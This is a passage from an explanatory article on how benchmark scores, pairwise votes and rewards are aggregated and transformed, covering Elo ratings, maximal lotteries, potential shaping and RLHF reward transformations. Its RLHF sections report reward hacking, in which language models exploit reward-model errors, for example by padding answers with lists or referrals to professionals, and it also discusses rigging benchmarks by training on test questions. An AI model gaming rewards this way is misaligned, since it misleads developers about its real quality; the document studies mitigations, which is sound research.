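The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics on all 57 MMLU subjects. Pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking in 94% of these cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. At least one of the three patterns held on every subject for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics.

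Much of this agreement comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one. With three of these accuracy metrics, majorities were always coherent. With one accuracy metric, running time and length, they were coherent in 81% of cases. Cycles are also less likely with few models, and the 60 random sets contained only three to five models each.

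The patterns were much rarer on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only four of 80 datasets had one of them, but 40 still gave a coherent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other despite cycles lower down. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. The shortlist excluded at least one model on 18 of the 19 datasets. The evaluator then has to choose from it by some other standard, such as accuracy.

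### Training on the tests

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in training to bring a model to first place. They assumed that the model would then score perfectly on those tests and that nothing else would change. They did this for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the number of tests needed for the median model.

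| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean score on MMLU is easy to manipulate because a few very large gains can offset small deficits everywhere else. A win rate limits how much a developer can gain on one test, since a model can't do better than beat all its rivals.

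But the median model is far from first place, and developers of strong models have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 22 under the win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. So pairwise majority protected best against cheating by developers of models near the top. The calculation also leaves out the other way to manipulate a win rate, entering extra models.

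Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the win rate, so no known method is fast on every possible benchmark. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both of these benchmarks.

HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, originally used mean win rates because its tests use different metrics. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, because win rates depend on which models are on the list and are sensitive to small differences in scores.

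### Cycles from chance alone

Cycles can occur even on a single test. Suppose each of three models has three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for A; 1, 6 and 8 for B; and 3, 5 and 7 for C. All three means are 5. One random run of A and one of B give nine equally likely pairs of scores. A wins five of the nine, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1 and its 9 beats all three of B's scores. B beats C with the same probability, 5/9, because its 6 beats two of C's scores and its 8 beats all three. C also beats A with probability 5/9, because its 3 beats one of A's scores and its 5 and 7 beat two each.

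More runs would only measure these probabilities more precisely. Applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change the probabilities either, so the cycle remains. If we compare each pair of models equally often, each model wins half of its comparisons and all three tie. If we remove C, A ranks above B.

First-order dominance rules out such cycles. If one option dominates another and we draw their scores independently, the dominant option wins at least as often as it loses, and dominance itself cannot form a cycle.

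### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

Some leaderboards have no test scores at all. On LMArena, users see answers from two models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Such leaderboards usually summarise the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a rating θᵢ and assumes that

chance that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape as i's lead grows. A computer finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same curve with different units. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1/(1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)). A lead of 200 points then means a 76% chance of winning, and 400 points means 91%. Replacing the 400 in the formula with 800 would double every lead without changing any prediction.

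The votes don't determine the spacing of the ratings either. Suppose three models have Elo ratings of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400. We can relabel each rating θ as a strength s = 10^(θ/400), which gives 316, 1,000 and 3,162. If we also replace the logistic curve with the formula sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), the predicted win probabilities stay the same. But the gaps between neighbouring models, which were both 200 Elo points, are now 684 and 2,162. Any other increasing relabelling fits the votes equally well if we adjust the formula to match.

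We can still test Bradley–Terry's predictions against the votes. If the first model beats the second 76% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts that the first beats the third 91% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, Bradley–Terry is wrong under every labelling. In the cycle of A, B and C, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating, so it predicts 50% for each pair when the actual win rate is 5/9 (56%).

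The order of fitted ratings doesn't depend on the labelling, but it can depend on which models are compared. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings rank models by their total wins. B wins 69.5% of its games and A wins 51%, so B ranks first even though A beats it more often than not. Without C, A would rank first. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, list this dependence among the weaknesses of Bradley–Terry rankings. They also list that adding a copy of a model can change how the others rank.

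These weaknesses don't necessarily matter much in practice. Lanctot and colleagues tested methods that choose which agents to compare on which task and update a ranking after each result. On artificial data, Elo reduced ranking errors reliably and about as well as Soft Condorcet Optimization. This newer method fits ratings by minimising a smoothed count of disagreements with the observed orders. It did significantly better than Elo on results from Atari games. Its best-fitting ratings are also guaranteed to put first any model that beats every other by majority.

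### Ratings from test questions

Item response theory applies the same idea to tests, with questions in place of opponents. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many AI benchmarks, uses its simplest version, the Rasch model. The chance that an AI model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty β is 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Because the fit estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare AI models that attempted different tasks.

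The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of AI progress, works with whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves all predictions unchanged. So does dividing every C and D by a positive number and multiplying every α by the same number. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published index instead sets its scale with two models, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150,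 according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. If these values were 100 and 200, every lead and every yearly gain in points would be five times as large.

As with Elo, we can stretch the scale unevenly. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 in the paper, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the two steps are about equal. If we relabel each capability C as e^C, the values become 4.95, 8.08 and 14.15, and the second step is almost twice as large as the first. The predicted scores stay the same if we replace C in the formula with the logarithm of the new value.

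The choice of scale affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues find that the best models have improved roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year. On the relabelled scale, the same models improve by 73% a year, which is exponential growth. They also find that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If we stretch all differences below the level the best models had reached by then by a factor of 1.96, progress becomes steady. If we also adjust the curves to match, the stretched scale fits the benchmark scores equally well.

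| Claim | Does it survive every increasing relabelling? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than o3 | Yes |
| A model is as capable as the best model of a year earlier | Yes |
| GPT-5 leads o3 by 0.14 units | No |
| The best models improve by 0.55 units a year | No |
| Progress sped up in April 2024 | No |

One reason to prefer the original scale is that all benchmarks have the same kind of curve on it and differ only in difficulty and slope. On the stretched scale, every curve that crosses the April 2024 level would need a kink there. The strength of this argument depends on how well the curves fit the scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explain 71% of the variation in scores on average.

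A unit from outside the benchmarks can also help. Ho and colleagues compare capabilities with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. A gain of 0.55 units, which takes about a year, corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Hours don't depend on the choice of curve for benchmark scores, but someone still has to judge whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten hours to twenty.

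The choice of benchmarks can change how models rank by capability. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, so adding more coding tests would probably raise their ratings. Because *Messier* uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, it compares only the order of 74 models with their order on Epoch's index.

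### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, an evaluator can recommend a mixture of models instead of a single winner. In a maximal lottery, the evaluator picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats the chosen model more than half the time on average. This is a mixed strategy in a game where the payoff is the margin, the share of votes one model wins against another minus the share it loses.

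In the cycle of A, B and C, all margins are 1/9, so the lottery gives each model a probability of 1/3. If one model beats every other, the lottery always chooses it. It therefore chooses A in the example where A beats B and C 51% of the time, while Bradley–Terry puts B first. Adding an exact copy of a model only divides that model's probability between the two copies.

A maximal lottery doesn't need ratings or an assumed curve, but it does depend on the sizes of the margins. Suppose A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.6. The lottery picks A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2. If we count only who wins each pair, each has probability 1/3.

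Khalaf and colleagues criticise maximal lotteries for being too sensitive to the mix of users. In their example, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. All margins within each group are 0.6. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others overall and the lottery always chooses it. If their share falls to 49%, model 3 beats model 1 by a tiny margin, and the lottery chooses each of them almost 50% of the time.

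The researchers propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of users. They tested it on LMArena votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery for the widest range of mixes divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries did better in the groups where the ordinary lottery was weakest and slightly worse where it was strongest.

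The result depends on which groups the evaluator decides to protect, and prompt language was the only grouping available in the LMArena data. If the same ordinary maximal lottery is best for each of two populations, it is also best for both together, but this can fail for robust lotteries when there are three or more models.

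## Which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged?

Reinforcement learning has to add up scores, unlike rankings and majority votes, because an agent collects rewards step by step and aims for a high total. Its actions often have uncertain results, so it also has to average that total over the possible outcomes. A change to the rewards is therefore safe only if the policy with the highest average total stays the same.

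Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent then receives a reward, which can depend on the old state s, the action a and the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

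The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 8.1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so the best policy stays the same.

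### Changing each reward separately

Suppose an agent can take one of two routes, with no randomness or discounting. One route gives three rewards of 1, and the other gives a single reward of 10. The totals are 3 and 10, so the second route is better. If we clip every reward to at most 1, the totals become 3 and 1, and the first route is better.

A strictly increasing transformation can cause the same reversal as clipping, which isn't strictly increasing. Taking cube roots leaves the rewards of 1 unchanged, so they still total 3, but turns the 10 into 2.15. Unlike minimax search, which only compares scores, the agent adds rewards before comparing totals, so their spacing matters even when every result is certain.

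Reward clipping became common through DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Its designers wanted it to learn many games with the same settings, but scores are far larger in some games than in others, and large variation in the values it was trying to learn could make training break down. They therefore clipped each reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where players score one point at a time. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses a simplified game of bowling to show how clipping can change the best policy. If each episode is a single throw and the reward is the number of pins knocked down, a policy that hits one pin is as good after clipping as one that hits all ten.

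Later methods let programs learn from the original rewards. PopArt, a 2016 method, continually shifts and rescales the values a program is learning so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pohlen and colleagues instead compress these values with a nonlinear function.

### Transforming values instead of rewards

DQN and its successors estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

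Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The program starts with rough estimates and repeatedly replaces each estimate on the left-hand side with the value computed on the right. When γ is below 1, each full round of replacements multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates approach the correct values.

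Pohlen and colleagues' program stores h(Q) instead of Q, where h is an increasing function. To update a stored value, it undoes h, adds the reward on the original scale and applies h again:

new stored value = E[h(r + γ max h⁻¹(stored value of a′ in s′))]

They call this update a transformed Bellman operator. For values of zero or more, their function is h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z, and for negative values, h(−z) = −h(z). A return of 100 becomes about 10, and a return of 10,000 becomes about 199. Because the program adds rewards before compressing the total, the route with a single reward of 10 still ranks higher. Without discounting, its stored value is 2.42, compared with 1.03 for the other route.

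Pohlen and colleagues prove that this method learns the right values in two cases:

- If h only multiplies by a positive number α, the stored values converge to α times the correct values, whether or not the environment involves chance.
- If h is any strictly increasing function and the environment is deterministic, the stored values converge to h of the correct values. Both the next state and the reward must be certain once the agent has chosen its action.

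In the deterministic case, undoing h cancels the h from the previous update, so the program in effect makes ordinary updates and relabels the results. The relabelling keeps the best action ranked first, as in minimax. In the linear case, multiplying by α before averaging also gives the same result as multiplying afterwards. The same reasoning would allow h to add a constant, because the program removes the constant before it adds the next reward.

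When outcomes are random and h is curved, the result is much weaker. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the updates converge if the discount factor γ is below 1/(L × M), where L is an upper bound on the slope of h and M is an upper bound on the slope of its inverse. For their function, L is 0.51 and M is 100, so γ must be below about 0.02, which means a reward one step away counts for less than 2% of its size. They trained with γ = 0.999, which they acknowledge is outside the range covered by the proof. The updates could still converge at higher discount factors, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

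Even if the program converges, it may choose wrongly, because the values it settles on may differ from h of the correct ones. Suppose one action gives 5 for certain, another gives 0 or 12 with equal chance, and the episode ends after either action. The program stores 1.50 for the first action and 1.36 for the second, so it takes the certain 5 even though the gamble averages 6. Chance nodes in games cause the same problem.

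The method still worked well in practice. Using the same settings for every game, Pohlen and colleagues' best program beat an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games. In Bowling it scored 211, compared with 161 for the human and 30 for Rainbow, an earlier program that clipped its rewards. The new program also learned from an expert's recorded games, so its higher score may have other causes. In a more direct test on six games, replacing the transformed update with the ordinary one made the results significantly worse. Replacing it with PopArt also made them worse, perhaps because the program encountered large rewards in the expert's games before PopArt had adjusted its scale. *Agent57* (2020), another Atari program, also uses transformed Bellman operators.

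### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends and γ is below 1, because every return rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). The best policy also stays the same if every episode has the same number of steps.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy if episodes vary in length. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching an exit and loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. A three-step route earns 7 points and an eight-step route earns 2. Adding 2 points to each step raises these totals to 13 and 18, so the longer route becomes better. If the agent can keep walking, it earns even more by delaying its exit as long as possible.

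Subtracting a constant can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can also give up after one step, for a total of −1. If we subtract 5 from every step of the original task, the short route to the exit is worth −8 and giving up is worth −6, so the agent gives up.

The problem is the same as adding points to every completed run while leaving crashed runs at zero. After an episode ends, the agent gets nothing more, and the added constant doesn't apply to those missing steps. For an episode of T steps, the constant adds

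c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of c/(1 − γ) that the agent receives when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step therefore affects choices in the same way as a penalty of 10 for finishing.

Researchers can also change how an agent behaves by choosing when an episode ends. According to Pohlen and colleagues, most people who train agents on Atari games end the episode when the player loses a life. This makes the agent more cautious, because it can earn no more rewards in an episode after losing a life.

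### Potential shaping

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away from it.

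*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a simple version of this problem. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer wants to add 3 points for each step towards the goal.

| Rewards | Step forward | Step back | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for going forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
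| Bonus of 3 forward, penalty of 3 back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With only the bonus, the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it can earn more by never arriving. Adding the penalty means it again loses 2 points on each round trip.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this solution. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

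γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the cycling example, there is no discounting and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal.

To see why this is safe, consider three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

After T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The return of every path from s₀ then falls by exactly Φ(s₀), and so does any average over those paths, so the result also holds when outcomes are random.

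Potential shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies. If there are several possible starting states, every policy's expected return falls by their average potential. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy that was one point below the best is still one point below it.

When episodes can end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the agent would have a reason to prefer endings with a high potential. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged, because it is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that can end, that potential breaks the rule unless c is zero.

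A time limit can cause the same problem. If training stops each episode after 100 steps and γ is 0.99, about 37% of the final state's potential remains in the return. The agent then has some reason to end the episode in a high-potential state, even if that state isn't otherwise useful.

The cancellation also assumes that the potentials stay the same. If a designer raises Φ(s₁) after the agent arrives in s₁ but before it leaves, the amount subtracted no longer matches the amount added. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that adjust the added rewards during training, and notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that don't change over time. One solution is to subtract the potential the state had when the agent arrived.

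A good potential is an estimate of how much return the agent can still expect. If the estimate were perfect, the best action in each state would have an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action would have a negative one. The agent could then choose well by looking only one step ahead. Klassen describes a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of steps needed, so a square eight squares from the goal gets a potential of −10.

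Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that shaping works like a choice of starting estimates. An agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimated action values. A poor potential can therefore slow learning, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

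### Which other additions are always safe?

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that adding any reward that doesn't come from a potential changes the best policy in at least one environment. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of addition guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer doesn't know how actions lead to new states.

To see why, suppose the added rewards total 5 along one path from a state and 3 along another. If the second path was originally better by 1, the first is better by 1 after the addition. An addition that preserves the best policy for any original rewards must therefore give the same total along every path from a given state. This total, H(s), is the next added reward plus the discounted total from the next state, γH(s′), so the added reward must equal H(s) − γH(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −H.

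The argument requires the agent to be able to choose between the two paths. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses this requirement to strengthen the converse for discounted tasks that never end. Even if the designer already knows that some moves are impossible, such as a robot passing through a wall, potential shaping can still be the only addition that is safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge. This is true if, whenever a state could lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them, one to each. The agent can then control which of the two states comes next in at least one environment consistent with the designer's knowledge.

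Other additions can still leave the best policy unchanged in some environments. For example, if the best policy leads all others by 5 points, a bonus that adds at most 1 point to any return can't change which policy is best. But to rely on this, the designer has to know something about the size of the lead.

### Reward functions that rank policies the same way

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, another change is safe. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, earning a reward of 4 for one and 6 for the other. We can change these rewards to 0 and 10, because the average is still 5 and the transition probabilities haven't changed. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution over next states. It can reverse which of two rewards is higher, so a safe change doesn't have to be an increasing function of the original reward.

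Redistribution is safe only while the probabilities stay the same. If the first state becomes nine times as likely as the second, the original rewards average 4.2 and the new ones average 1. An agent that could get 3 for certain from another action should then take that action under the new rewards but not under the original ones. This matters when researchers learn a reward function in a simulation and then use it in the real world, where the probabilities are slightly different. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can have the same expected rewards in the first environment but completely different ones wherever the probabilities have changed.

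*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if we can turn one into the other by a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

This fits the rule from expected-utility theory, with the return as the utility and whole paths as the outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show which changes to the rewards along paths that can occur produce a positive affine change of the return. Scaling the rewards scales the return, and potential shaping shifts it by a constant if all possible starting states have the same potential. Differences in potential between starting states don't affect the comparison of policies, because the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts.

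More changes are safe if only the best policies have to stay the same. Suppose an agent makes one choice between three actions with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the episode then ends. Changing the rewards to 10, 1 and 4 keeps the first action best but reverses the order of the other two. Skalse and Abate describe all such changes with a function ψ that gives each state a new value. The new rewards R′ keep exactly the same best policies if some ψ satisfies

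E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was among the best under the old rewards. We can therefore choose any new values for the states and give the best actions the rewards that produce these values. All other actions can have any rewards that leave them worse. Clipping fails this test in the bowling example because it makes many more throws count as the best.

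This larger class of changes is less useful because a designer can't check the condition without knowing the best actions, and finding them is usually the purpose of training. Training also often fails to reach the best policy. An agent that never discovers the first action in the example would choose the second under the old rewards and the third under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

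### Learning rewards from comparisons

Researchers sometimes infer a reward function by asking people to compare examples of behaviour. Even perfect answers may not determine the relative spacing of the rewards. Suppose every episode lasts one step, and people always prefer the example with the higher reward. Their answers show the order of the rewards and which ones are better than nothing. Any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero fits these answers equally well, but it can change the best policy if the results of actions are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues find that in some other environments, comparing sums of several rewards determines the reward function up to multiplication by a positive constant.

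Mistakes can make the comparisons more informative. If people choose the worse example more often when the two returns are close, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. Skalse and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake follows the same logistic curve as in Bradley–Terry ratings, with a known steepness. With unlimited comparisons of this kind between stretches of behaviour of any length, researchers could recover the exact reward for every possible step. In one-step episodes, the spacing they recover between rewards comes entirely from the assumed curve, so it will be wrong if people's mistakes follow a different curve.

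## What do the reward transformations used to train language models change?

Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually itself a language model, that scores each answer. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula with answers in place of models, so the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic curve. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

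### A separate shift for each prompt

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question at 1 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt at 0 and 2. It predicts that 88% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. If we add 100 to the scores of both poems, the predictions stay the same. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any number C(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. We therefore can't learn from the comparisons whether the better poem is a better answer than the better tax advice.

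These shifts do no harm if the developers train on average scores. The developers choose the prompts, so a shift adds the same amount to every language model's average. Different potentials for the starting states have the same effect in potential shaping.

The shifts matter once the developers apply a curved transformation. If they replace each score r with log(1 + r), the gap between the two poems is 1.10 with the original scores but only 0.02 after the shift of 100. The difference between the poems would then have almost no effect on training, because of a shift that the comparisons don't determine.

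### Staying close to the starting model

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that trains on its scores for long enough tends to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

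For a single prompt, the best possible model is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(Z π\*(y)/π₀(y)), and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

The table applies this formula to three answers that are equally likely at the start.

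| Change | Rewards | β | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| Add 10 | 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| Double | 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |
| Double, and double β | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| Square | 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.6% |
| Square root | 0, 1, 1.41 | 1 | 12.8%, 34.7%, 52.5% |

Adding a constant C to the rewards multiplies every e^(r/β) by e^(C/β), which cancels when we divide by Z. Each prompt has its own Z, so C can differ between prompts. Multiplying the rewards by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. If the multiplier differs between prompts, the model can move further from its starting point on some prompts than on others.

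Other increasing transformations preserve the order of the answers but change how strongly training favours the better ones. Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards, so only a transformation that preserves all differences leaves every probability unchanged. As β approaches zero, the model's probability concentrates on the highest-reward answer, so only the order of the rewards matters, as in best-of-n selection.

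### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues asked which increasing transformation developers should use. They started from a goal that doesn't mention rewards: the trained model should answer as the starting model would if we kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y should then be proportional to

π₀(y) × (chance that y is good).

The optimum of KL-regularised training has the same form with β = 1, except that e^(r(y)) takes the place of the chance. The right reward is therefore the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good. (With another β, training raises this chance to the power 1/β.)

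They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Under Bradley–Terry, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), so the transformed reward is

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Any shift C(x) changes r and r_ref equally, so it cancels out. The curve is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it. Raising the reward from four points below the reference to two below adds 1.89 to the transformed reward, while raising it from two points above to four above adds only 0.11.

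Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between the answers, and that a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

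They tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness (44,000 examples) and harmlessness (42,000). They used half of each set to fit reward models and the other half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two other models judged the results. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. It also made the trained model less likely to write everything as a list or tell the user to consult a professional, both of which raise scores without improving the answer.

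Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference to the results, as expected, since a shift does not change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward, because zero has no fixed meaning on the reward model's scale.

### Adding several rewards

The logarithm can also combine rewards for different qualities. The sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probabilities' product. If the judgements are independent, that product is the chance that an answer is good on every count. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness. For another answer, the figures are 45% and 99%. The raw scores have equal sums, so training on them doesn't favour either answer. With transformed scores, the products are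 0.81 and 0.45, so training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 1.8.

The independence assumption concerns judgements of a fixed answer. It fails if, for example, the same strict 10% of raters reject the first answer on both counts. The chance that the answer is good on both counts is then 0.90 instead of 0.81.

In the experiments, the sum of transformed rewards did better than a weighted sum of raw rewards, even when the researchers chose the best of nine weights for the raw sum. It also did better in best-of-n selection from up to 191 answers, which involves no training. Transforming a single reward can't change which answer is selected in best-of-n, so the improvement there must come from how the two rewards combine.

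The measure of success somewhat favoured the method, since an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who would accept a slightly less harmless answer for a much more helpful one would need another measure. Choosing the reference values also weights the two qualities, because lowering the reference for one makes its reward flatten out sooner, which gives the other more influence.

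### A later comparison of transformations

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the log-sigmoid with several other transformations. The researchers propose σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and had a second language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often the trained model won, after adjusting for answer length.

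| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid with a reference | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that the raw score caused, but left the model slightly worse than at the start. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off.

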